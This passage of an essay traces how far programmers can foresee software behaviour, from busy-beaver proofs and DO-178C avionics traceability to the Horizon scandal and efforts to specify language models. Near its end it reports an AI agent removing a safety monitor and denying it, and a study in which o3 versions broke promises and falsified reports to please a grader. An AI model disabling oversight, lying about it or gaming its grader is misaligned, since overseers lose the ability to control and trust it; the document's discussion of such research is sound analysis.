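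An online group that Tristan Stérin started in 2022 wrote programs called "deciders", each of which determines whether many machines with similar behaviour ever stop. Most of them rely on an idea close to the invariant in Hoare's logic. The decider looks for a set of situations that includes the starting one, contains none in which the machine stops, and cannot be left by taking another step. If it finds such a set, the machine never stops. The deciders could not settle thirteen machines, and each of these needed its own proof. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps.

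In spring 2024 a contributor who uses the name mxdys released a complete proof in Coq, a proof checker comparable to Lean. The proof for one of the thirteen machines takes almost 7,000 lines. Coq also checks that no machine was left out, which readers could hardly have confirmed themselves across 181 million cases.

Experts have also been too pessimistic about the game. In 1963 Radó called the problem for four states "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a solution in 1983, then predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value for five. Both men were right that there is no general method, but they underestimated what people could do without one.

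### Programs that contain open problems

A larger machine, with 25 states, can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The machine takes each of these even numbers in turn, tries the possible pairs of primes, moves on if a pair adds up to the number, and stops if none does. Its author can say exactly what it does at each stage, but can't say whether it will ever stop without settling the conjecture.

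Likewise, a 744-state machine runs for ever only if the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, is true. Watching the machine run, for however long, could not prove the hypothesis.

There is also a machine with 748 states that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If the axioms are consistent, it never stops. But by a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, nobody can then prove from those axioms that they are consistent, so nobody can prove from them that the machine runs for ever. Hoare's 1969 claim that people can in principle find out all the consequences of running a program from its text is therefore too strong for runs that never stop, at least if people have to argue from a fixed set of axioms. It does hold for a run that stops, because anyone can trace it to the end.

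### Turing's Manchester program

In his 1950 article, Turing described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and, when given a sixteen-figure number, returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the output for a number they had not tried.

Turing was answering people who thought they could rule out exact laws of human behaviour because nobody had found any. He argued that if observation could always reveal a machine's laws, it should do so in a reasonable time, "say a thousand years". At one reply every two seconds, an observer could collect about 16 billion replies in that time, covering less than two in a million of the 10¹⁶ possible sixteen-figure inputs, counting those with leading zeros.

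The replies may contain enough information to identify the program. If Turing's units were binary digits, there are at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of that size. A sixteen-figure reply can carry about 53 binary digits of information, so replies to about twenty well-chosen inputs might be enough to identify the right one. But an observer could not practically search through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. Turing's challenge does not prove that no shortcut exists, and he did not include the program in the article.

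Turing's example also tests an observer rather than the programmer. It shows that people who see only a machine's replies may be unable to predict the next one, even if the machine is small, contains no random element and always follows its instructions. Turing had the program and could work out any reply by following it, with or without the computer, so the example doesn't show that authors can't foresee what their programs will do.

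### Programs that people can analyse

The theorems still allow many proofs about particular programs, such as the short one for the summing program. A proof can sometimes establish what no experiment could. People have proved that the slowest of the thirteen machines eventually settles into a repeating pattern, although a computer taking a billion steps a second would need more than 10³⁵ years to reach it.

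Those machines were also found by searching through every possible table, not designed for a purpose. Turing remarked that most of the programs people could put into a machine would make it do something that they could not make sense of or that looked completely random. But programmers mostly write programs whose workings they can explain, so the worst cases in the theorems are a poor guide to ordinary software.

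Programmers can also limit what they write. Naur gave up his test for equality and had the machine repeat the calculation a fixed number of times. The loop was then certain to end regardless of rounding, though he still had to show that that many repetitions gave an accurate enough answer.

Some programming systems enforce such limits. Coq's own language accepts only functions that it can confirm will finish. Linux lets people load small programs into its kernel, in a form called eBPF, only after a checker has confirmed that they will stop and use only permitted memory. Neither system contradicts the results of Turing and Rice, because each rejects any program it cannot confirm, including some that would have met its requirements. This restricts what programmers can write, but they know that every accepted program will stop.

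Knowing for certain that a program will stop may be of little use if it runs for a thousand years first. Wiener's objection that people may understand a machine too late also applies to proofs that take decades to find. A programmer who needs to know in time what a program will do has to choose a design that makes the important questions easy to answer before writing most of the instructions.

Programmers can therefore foresee only chosen properties of particular programs. They can know that a loop ends or that a total is right if somebody has shown it and the assumptions about the machine and its data hold. Having written every instruction helps, because it gives the programmer an exact text to reason about. But until somebody has done that reasoning, the programmer may have to run the program to find out what it does, like anyone else.

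## What safety standards and courts expect of software, and how learned systems fit

Airline passengers cannot check whether anyone has done that reasoning for the software on their aircraft, so regulators require manufacturers to provide evidence of it. For civil aircraft, manufacturers usually follow DO-178, a standard from RTCA, an American non-profit through which industry and government agree on technical rules. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the current version as ED-12C.

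LDRA's *DO-178C* dates the first version of the standard to 1982, a rewritten DO-178B to 1992 and the current DO-178C to 2011. According to Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?*, the committees moved from prescribing procedures to setting objectives. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as a way to show that software meets the legal requirements, though the standard is not itself a law.

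Software must meet more objectives if its failure could do more harm. Tests must also exercise more of its code, a measure engineers call structural coverage.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
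| D | Minor | 26 | No coverage requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No coverage requirement |

At Level A, someone other than the developer must do the checking for 30 of the 71 objectives.

The clauses of DO-178C correspond closely to the three parts of the ideal of total control. Section 5 requires complete specification. Developers must refine the system's requirements into high-level software requirements and then into low-level ones, from which a programmer can write the code without further information. Section 6 requires foresight. Reviewers must work out, for example, the longest time the program can take, and every test needs an expected result. Developers must also check the machine's obedience by running the tests on the compiled program. At Level A, they must examine any machine instructions the compiler added that do not correspond to the source code. Chun criticised programmers for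 overlooking this gap between source code and machine instructions.

Developers must also document the links between all these items, a practice called traceability. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* explains that every requirement must trace down to code and all code must trace back up to a requirement. In DO-178B, traceability was already meant to reveal undocumented code. DO-178C made the two directions explicit and required developers to keep the links as records. Jama Software, which credits DO-178B with introducing the upward direction, is therefore closer to the truth than Electronic Design's *DO-178C Enhances Safety-Critical Avionics Software Development*, which credits DO-178C.

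### Tracing an altitude alarm

Suppose a manufacturer has this requirement: "The alarm shall sound when the aircraft is below the selected altitude and the landing gear is up." The low-level requirement names the variables and states that the alarm is off in all other cases. A programmer can then write one line of code:

alarm = (altitude < selected) and (gear is up)

Three tests are enough for Level A.

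| Test | Altitude | Selected altitude | Gear | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 feet | 1,000 feet | Up | Alarm |
| 2 | 1,000 feet | 1,000 feet | Up | Silence |
| 3 | 990 feet | 1,000 feet | Down | Silence |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in altitude, so together they show that altitude alone can change the result. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the landing gear. Engineers call the requirement to show this for every condition modified condition/decision coverage. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations, but eleven tests are often enough to meet the requirement.

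If the programmer forgets the landing gear, the alarm sounds in test 3, which reveals the mistake. An unwanted addition is harder to catch. Suppose the programmer leaves in an extra condition, "or test mode is on", from an earlier experiment. All three tests still pass, because test mode is off in each. But the coverage analysis shows that no test has demonstrated the effect of the extra condition. The developer then looks for a requirement behind it, finds none, and must remove the condition or justify it. Power Peg, the old function in Knight Capital's trading software, was a leftover of this kind.

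As with a program proof, every link can hold even when the requirement is wrong. For example, if pilots also needed a warning with the gear down but the requirement omitted it, all three tests would still pass.

### Tracing a network that recognises runways

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) included a visual landing guidance system as an example in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. A simplified requirement might be that the system correctly marks the runway in at least 99.9% of daylight camera images taken within five kilometres of it.

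The first link fails because nobody can refine this requirement into low-level ones that tell a programmer which weights to use. The weights come from training on images that people have labelled. A developer could call the finished list of weights the low-level design, and the code would then trace to it perfectly, since the code only has to multiply and add the numbers in the list. But an inspector would not find a requirement that any single weight serves. In a 2025 presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, the SAE International and EUROCAE committee writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft also said that people cannot directly trace a design made by a machine to what the system is supposed to do.

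The inspector also cannot show that the network has no unintended behavior. The network may have learned to rely on the pattern of fields around the airports in its training images, and there is no line like "or test mode is on" to delete. Structural coverage no longer helps. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. A test with one photograph of a runway at noon would achieve full coverage without showing how the network performs at dusk.

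Engineers can still test the network against the requirement, but they do so statistically, by running it on images it was not trained on and counting its mistakes. If it makes none in n independent images, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n, so 3,000 images without a mistake would support the 99.9% requirement. This calculation holds only if the test images resemble those the aircraft will encounter, so 3,000 pictures of dry runways would be poor evidence of how the network performs on snow-covered ones.

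A network with fixed weights and ordinary arithmetic gives the same answer every time it receives the same image, although EUROCAE's page for its working group, *WG-114*, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". Bezzecchi and colleagues are more accurate when they write that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, and that the difference lies in where the behaviour comes from. The network still executes its program exactly, but it lacks the complete written specification that the standard requires.

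### Learning assurance

EASA's main answer is "learning assurance", a set of planned activities meant to show that people have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The developer must also show that the trained model meets its requirements at a stated level of performance and still works on new inputs and under small disturbances.

The developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate and sets requirements for the data. The developer then checks that the images cover those conditions and are labeled correctly, and keeps the images for training, validation and testing separate. After training, the developer estimates how well the model's performance will carry over to new images, tests the model on independent data and shows that moving it to the aircraft's computer has not made it worse. The developer also keeps records linking each version of the model to its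 data and training run.

These records restore a kind of traceability by showing how the network's weights were produced, which helps an investigator who finds a batch of wrongly labelled images. But they don't connect any weight to a purpose, whereas the trace for the altitude alarm shows why the line of code is there. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2026 paper from the German Aerospace Center's repository, adds that EASA sets high-level objectives but gives little guidance on how to turn assumptions about operations into requirements for the network, or how to trace one to the other.

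Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA would at first consider only models trained before use on labelled examples, and would exclude them from the two highest levels. Developers also cannot claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

The agency is now turning its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also released a draft of further guidance on systems that learn by trial and error and on operations that may have no human user present. In a paper for a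 September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) conceded that learned behaviour "may be difficult to describe fully" through requirements passed down from the system to its parts.

The FAA has started from individual applications instead. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computing. A pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, so the function is at Level D. The company described the network's design, data, training and test results, and the FAA agreed on what evidence would count. This case is much easier than recognising runways because engineers can compare the network's answers with those of the algorithm it replaces, whereas no written algorithm gives the correct answer for every photograph.

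Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that the FAA, in its 2024 roadmap for AI, expects manufacturers to show that an AI system's decisions are traceable to requirements. The FAA thus plans to apply the older expectation of software directly to learned systems.

### The standard from SAE and EUROCAE

SAE International, which writes engineering standards for vehicles and aircraft, formed a joint committee with EUROCAE in 2019. According to the committee's presentation, the existing standards assume requirements based on knowledge, code traceable to those requirements, and a design made "by humans for humans".

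The draft aviation standard ARP6983/ED-324 adds a stage for data, training and model testing between the design of the whole system and the ordinary software standards. Once the model is finished, programmers implement it as they would any other software. The draft covers only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service, and only up to Level C.

The committee explains the cap as a precaution against a new technology, and arithmetic also supports the cap. Regulators want failures with major effects to occur less than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and catastrophic failures less than about once in a billion. By the same 3/n rule, engineers would need about 300,000 hours without a failure to support the first figure, which is hard but conceivable with simulators and a fleet of aircraft, and three billion hours to support the second. Statistical evidence can therefore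 replace a written specification only where the consequences of failure are limited, unless people find some other argument for the network's safety.

The FAA has objected that the draft concentrates on how developers make a model and doesn't cover the finished model enough. The agency wants requirements for measurable properties, such as expected error and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. The objection is reasonable, because a careful process can still produce a bad network. But measurements on test data can also mislead if the data was prepared carelessly.

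The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025. It aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. EUROCAE still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026, and plans to publish supporting material in 2027.

Designers can also put ordinary code around a network. For example, a program might compare the runway's position in the image with the position given by satellite navigation and an airport database, and reject the network's output if the two differ by more than fifty metres. Like the altitude alarm, this check traces to a requirement. But it needs an independent source of information, and pilots may want the network most when satellite navigation has failed.

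### Factories and cars

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, such as those that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency. It has four safety integrity levels, the fourth being the strictest. A table in the software part of the 2010 edition rates "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended" for levels 2 through 4.

This entry covers only the use of AI to correct faults in a running system, and a developer may still use a technique that is "not recommended" by giving detailed reasons. It is therefore not a ban on AI, though people sometimes read it as one. Still, the standard's other techniques suit written programs far better than trained networks.

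In January 2024 the international standards organisations ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It places AI technologies in three classes: those that existing safety standards can handle, those that need additional methods, and those for which no known methods are adequate. The report contains no binding requirements, and ISO and IEC then began work on a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would add some. The IEC 61508 committee has been drafting a third edition of that standard.

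Car makers began to deal with part of the problem before they had a standard for AI. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electronics, while ISO 21448 covers those that arise when everything works as designed, such as when a camera system fails to recognise a pedestrian against low sun. Turing's "errors of conclusion" are of this second kind.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. Manufacturers are to set safety requirements for the AI component and its data, look for the causes of its errors, and monitor its performance after the vehicles are sold. They use the evidence to argue in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable. This allows behaviour that nobody specified in detail, but it relies more on the judgement of whoever assesses the argument. A publicly available specification (PAS) has less standing than a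 full ISO standard and lasts six years at most, so ISO will have to convert this one into a full standard, replace it or let it lapse by the end of 2030.

### The safety record

The best defence of DO-178 is the safety record of airliners whose software was certified under it. They have carried billions of passengers, and no fatal crash is known to have happened because such software failed to meet its approved requirements. Test flights alone could not have guaranteed this, since a single aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours. The standard instead requires people to reason about the code and check one another's reasoning, which they can do only if the code and its purpose are written down.

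The record is weaker evidence that the requirements themselves are right. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a program called MCAS received false readings from one sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down, as its requirements specified. Traceability could not help, because the fault was in the requirements.

It is also hard to tell how much of aviation's good safety record is due to traceability. Aviation also relies on duplicate computers, trained pilots and a long tradition of investigating accidents. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and a second one might have saved both flights without changing how Boeing documented the code. Learned systems can also have duplicates, monitors and investigators, but their behaviour cannot be explained line by line, and aviation has no comparable experience with safety-critical software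 that lacks such an explanation.

### The presumption that a computer was working

English courts have been much less suspicious of computers than aviation regulators have. They had long presumed that mechanical instruments, such as traffic lights, were working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Parliament made an exception for computers in section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reprints in part. A court could admit a computer's statement as evidence only if someone showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the statement. There also had to be no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use had made the statement inaccurate.

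In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, consulted on dropping this rule. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage* quotes the reply from the Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions. The Post Office called the rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint" and wanted courts to presume that the machine was in working order. The Commission recommended repeal in 1997, partly because the legal scholar Colin Tapper had argued that most computer errors are either obvious at once or come from wrong data. Parliament passed the repeal in 1999, and courts have applied the general presumption to computers since it took effect in 2000.

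Tapper's argument resembles the claim of obedience. If a machine only does what it is told, a wrong figure must come from whoever entered the data. But this leaves out mistakes by the people who wrote the program, such as the precision error in Wilkes's EDSAC program, which had nothing to do with the data.

### Horizon

The repeal coincided with the introduction of Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to Post Office branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for shortfalls in their accounts. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reports more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015 that relied on Horizon evidence, or about 53 a year. Computer Weekly puts the average for the seven years before Horizon at six a year.

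In 2015, a subpostmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland recorded the arrival of £8,000 in cash, but the screen did not move on, so she pressed the key three more times. Horizon recorded £8,000 each time, and her branch appeared to be £24,000 short. The processor had executed its instructions correctly, but the result was a false debt. Whether the "computer" was working properly depends on whether the word includes the program and its screens, which the presumption does not specify.

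A defendant could rebut the presumption with evidence that the software might have been faulty, and the prosecution would then have to prove that it was sound. But the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records, and a subpostmaster with an unexplained shortfall often had no other evidence. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause such shortfalls, and in May 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in a single Act.

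The presumption made these prosecutions easier, but it probably did not cause them alone. The Post Office failed to disclose what it knew about faults, and many defendants pleaded guilty under pressure, so no court examined the evidence against them. Section 69 had also been a weak safeguard. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that a shop's tills had been working, without requiring a computer expert. A Fujitsu witness could probably have satisfied Section 69 in many Horizon trials.

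### Where reform stands

The Ministry of Justice called for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti moved an amendment to bring back section 69, in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). She withdrew it and returned in March with a new version, which would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew this too, trusting the minister to continue working on rules and guidance, so the presumption remained in force. After meeting the minister, Lord Arbuthnot had the impression that she meant to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead of legislation (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

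The practical case for keeping some presumption is that computer evidence appears in huge numbers of prosecutions, including those for driving offences, and trials would slow down if prosecutors had to prove every device reliable. Harold Thimbleby, a computer scientist who wants reform, accepts that the presumption speeds up litigation, but objects that it does so by avoiding technical examination. Lord Arbuthnot replied to the worry about delay that courts still function in France, which requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and in Germany, which requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He took both examples from the minister's letter.

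The ministry would limit any reform to evidence that software, including AI, generates, such as the output of accounting systems. It would leave out evidence that a device merely records, such as photographs and breathalyser readings. This boundary is doubtful, because a breathalyser also uses software to turn a sensor's signal into a figure.

The presumption that a computer was working properly is less useful for learned systems, even when it is true. Suppose a face-recognition program matches a defendant to an image from a security camera. The match can be wrong even if the computer had no fault and the program ran exactly as built, because such programs make some errors in normal operation. A court would need to know how often this program is wrong on images of similar quality, and the presumption does not provide that number.

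## Whether the behaviour of learned systems can be written down in advance

A face-recognition program has one task, so a court can ask how often it makes mistakes. General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have no fixed task. People ask them for legal advice, computer programs and jokes, and let some of them work on a computer for hours. To specify such a system completely, its developers would have to write down what it should do in all these cases. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can do this, and about whether people can control the systems without a complete specification.

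### Proofs about the world outside the computer

Some researchers want to regain control through formal specification and proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose that a safety-critical AI system should come with three things. A "world model" describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A "safety specification" states which effects are acceptable. A "verifier" produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may set an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than rule it out.

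Hoare used P {Q} R to state a similar guarantee about a program's variables, and Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend such guarantees beyond the computer. Suppose a neural network controls the batteries on an electricity grid. The world model might describe how fast the grid's frequency falls when a power station fails, and the specification might require the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. Engineers could write a program that checks each action the neural network proposes and switches to a simple backup controller whenever it cannot prove that the frequency will stay within the limits. They would not have to prove anything about the neural network's weights.

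This approach avoids the problem that nobody can trace a weight to a requirement. But the guarantee is only as reliable as the world model, so Brian Cantwell Smith's objection to program proof applies too. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that world models will be imperfect and want them to include explicit uncertainty. But a probability calculated from the dangers people have listed still leaves out any danger nobody thought of.

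"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024) grades safety specifications on a scale whose top grade would encode everything people might want in every situation. The proposal does not depend on reaching that grade, because a narrow specification can be enough for a narrow job, such as keeping a power grid's frequency within limits that engineers can measure. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether a system that advises millions of people is harming them. To specify that system's behaviour, someone would have to define harm to a person mathematically and model how people respond to advice.

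The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme on these lines that Dalrymple directed. The agency has since shifted the programme from specialised AI systems towards mathematical tools for modelling and proof. Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the paper, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop a system that estimates how likely another AI's action is to cause harm, which is a weaker safeguard than a proof. AI systems have become much better at writing proofs, which helps with the verifier, so most of the remaining difficulty lies in describing the world and deciding what to require.

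### Systems that people grow

Programmed control relied on a person writing the behaviour, and other writers think no one does this for learned systems. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrowed from his colleague Chris Olah. Developers set the conditions for growth but do not design the structure that results. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) "Grown, Not Crafted".

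For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, w, and its developers want it to output 6 when the input is 2. The squared error is (2w − 6)², and its slope is 4(2w − 6). If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the slope is −16. The training program moves w by a tenth of the slope in the opposite direction, which gives 2.6. The next two steps give 2.92 and 2.984, and w keeps approaching 3, although nobody typed in that number.

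A large language model has billions of weights, and its developers usually cannot say what any one of them does. They understand the training procedure, because people wrote it, but this tells them little about how the finished network works. Turing described the teacher of a learning machine as being in much the same position.

Amodei contrasts learned systems with ordinary software, in which a video-game character speaks a line because a person programmed it. He overstates the difference, since nobody specifically programmed Horizon, which is ordinary software, to create false debts. But when ordinary software goes wrong, programmers can usually find the code responsible and explain it.

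The comparison with growth can also hide how much people decide. They choose the training examples, write the graders that score the model's answers, and choose which version to release. These decisions are a kind of authorship, and people can be responsible for them without knowing what the weights mean.

Amodei is hopeful and wants researchers to learn to look inside networks. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models this way by 2027. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build a superhuman AI with anything like present methods, and call for an international halt. They argue that training a system to behave well does not determine what it will pursue once it is more capable. For example, evolution gave people a taste for energy-rich food, but people then invented sucralose, which is sweet and provides almost no energy.

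The sucralose example shows that a selection process can produce preferences its criterion does not describe. It is weaker evidence about how far an AI system would depart from its developers' wishes, because developers, unlike evolution, have a purpose in mind and can test a system, change its training and try again.

### Control without full foresight

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think people can control a model without being able to specify or explain it completely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They recommend methods engineers already use, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and limiting a system's access to what its job requires.

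A model probably cannot contain all the necessary safeguards. A person planning a fraud may ask only for a persuasive email, and the model has no information about who will receive it. Email filters and banks have information that the model lacks, so some defences belong with them. Even a perfect written description of a model's behaviour would therefore not make its use safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect commercial pressure to help, because a company that deploys unreliable AI will lose money. But a company may learn this only after a huge loss, as Knight Capital did. The argument is stronger where mistakes are small and frequent enough to learn from.

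Monitoring also works only if the system cannot disable it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, mentions OpenAI's disclosure that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Someone found out, which supports the view that people can catch what they did not foresee. But the agent should never have had enough access to remove the monitor, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own rule about limited access would have forbidden that. Their approach needs less foresight than a complete specification does, but somebody still has to anticipate which permissions are dangerous.

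### OpenAI's Model Spec

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public document, describes how the company wants its models to behave. It assigns every instruction a level of authority. Root-level rules, which are mostly prohibitions, come first, and neither developers nor users can override them. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by instructions from developers and then those from users. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. If two root-level rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

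OpenAI wrote many detailed defaults into this version. The company accepted that a model could in theory derive some of them from broader principles, but thought that doing so each time was impractical and would make the model less predictable.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that some rules compensated for earlier models' lack of intelligence. One rule was to show their work before answering a hard calculation, which newer models learned to do in training without the rule. But OpenAI also argued that intelligence does not settle which trade-offs to make between values, so people still need a public text they can argue about. Although it publishes the Spec, the company explicitly rejected the idea of complete specification. It compared the Spec to a constitution that cannot anticipate every case, and denied claiming that "we can write down everything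 that matters".

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company retired most of its detailed style guidance and added guidance on how models should use past conversations and other context to understand what people want.

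OpenAI had already asked models in 2025 to respect both the wording and the intent of instructions, so Constantin overstates the change by describing the new version as asking the model to grasp what people want rather than follow instructions word for word. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The chain of command is fundamentally the same, and OpenAI did not change its red lines, which forbid uses such as making biological weapons. OpenAI did weaken one rule by moving the instruction to control side effects from the root level to the user level, so a user can now explicitly override it.

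OpenAI also limited the new role for judgment. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it warns that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases people did not anticipate, but one that privately decides what someone "really" wants takes the decision away from them. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that the user may regret it, but should not act as if the user had already changed their mind. Unlike Wiener's clever Greek slave, the model is supposed to offer its judgment and leave the decision to the user.

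### Claude's constitution

Anthropic relied more openly on judgment in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. The company acknowledged that rules are predictable and harder for users to argue their way around, but it generally preferred to cultivate good values and judgment, partly because rules cannot anticipate every situation.

Anthropic's further reason concerned how learned systems generalise. Developers might train a model always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional subject, even when this does not help the person. Anthropic worries that the model may learn something broader, such as caring more about protecting itself from blame than about the person. A rule used in training can therefore change behaviour in cases its author never considered, whereas in ordinary software it would affect only the cases that meet its condition.

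| | Model Spec, October 2025 | Model Spec, October 2026 | Claude's constitution, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that users cannot override | Root-level and system-level rules | Largely the same rules | Seven "hard constraints", and limits that Anthropic or developers set |
| Guidance for other cases | Many detailed defaults | Five values, fewer defaults and more about context | Values, with reasons for them |
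| What judgment is for | Applying instructions and defaults | Serving human intent where instructions run out | Acting as a good and wise agent would, without undermining human oversight |

OpenAI and Anthropic both use fixed rules for the gravest cases, such as help with weapons capable of mass casualties, where one wrong exception could be disastrous, but they differ more about everything else. Mowshowitz thinks the contrast widened in October, because OpenAI still writes mainly about principles of action while Anthropic writes about character. He also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so a model learns little from them about hard cases. If he is right, OpenAI has asked models to use more judgment without giving them much help.

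A published text does not show how a model behaves, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. To measure how closely they follow it, the company wrote test situations for as many of the Spec's statements as possible. OpenAI explains on its alignment blog that it samples a model's answer to each one and has another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grade it, with the Spec among the grader's instructions. People check the scoring guides against answers they have labelled themselves.

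This lets engineers trace each requirement to a test, but not to the part of the network that meets it. A good score may mean only that the model has learned what graders like.

### Models that follow their grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility in reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automatic, scores a model's attempts and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. Both models behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

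Researchers at the safety laboratory Apollo Research and at OpenAI found a way to separate the two. They had a language model write thousands of fictional memos, articles and textbooks in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no examples of AI behaviour to imitate.

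They measured the difference between the copies as

gap = R(grader wants f, other wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, other wants f)

where R is how often the model does f. If f is using single quotation marks in code, a large positive gap means that the model uses whichever marks it has learned that the grader likes. The researchers also tried two other matters of style. As the rival authority they used OpenAI's leadership, the users of coding assistants or a fictional European law.

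One study applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. On average over fourteen coding tests, the grader's influence grew as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap between them changed little.

The next test examines honesty instead of style. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needs the tool to finish its task. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

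| Version of o3 | After documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | After documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite of what the grader wants. The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high in the first column as in the second for the early version, and about 68 times as high for the late version. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

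The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents about finishing the task did not make it less honest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour.

Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right authority, but on three of four tests it rated the model trained to please users as slightly more responsive to the grader. The trend in the o3 results was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the others. Because these versions of o3 had no safety training, the percentages do not apply to the model OpenAI released.

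The experiment still shows a problem with writing down a learned system's behaviour in advance. Developers can write "do not lie", grade for honesty and get an honest model, but its honesty may depend on what it has learned about the grader. Samuel could prevent a simpler version of this problem in his checkers program because he could read its formula.

### Explaining a network

If researchers could read a network as Samuel read his formula, they might see directly whether it was following a grader. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team originally aimed to fully understand a network's mechanisms by splitting it into components that people can interpret and describing how they work together. On 3 December 2026 he announced that the team had moved most of its effort to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6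 to 18 months.

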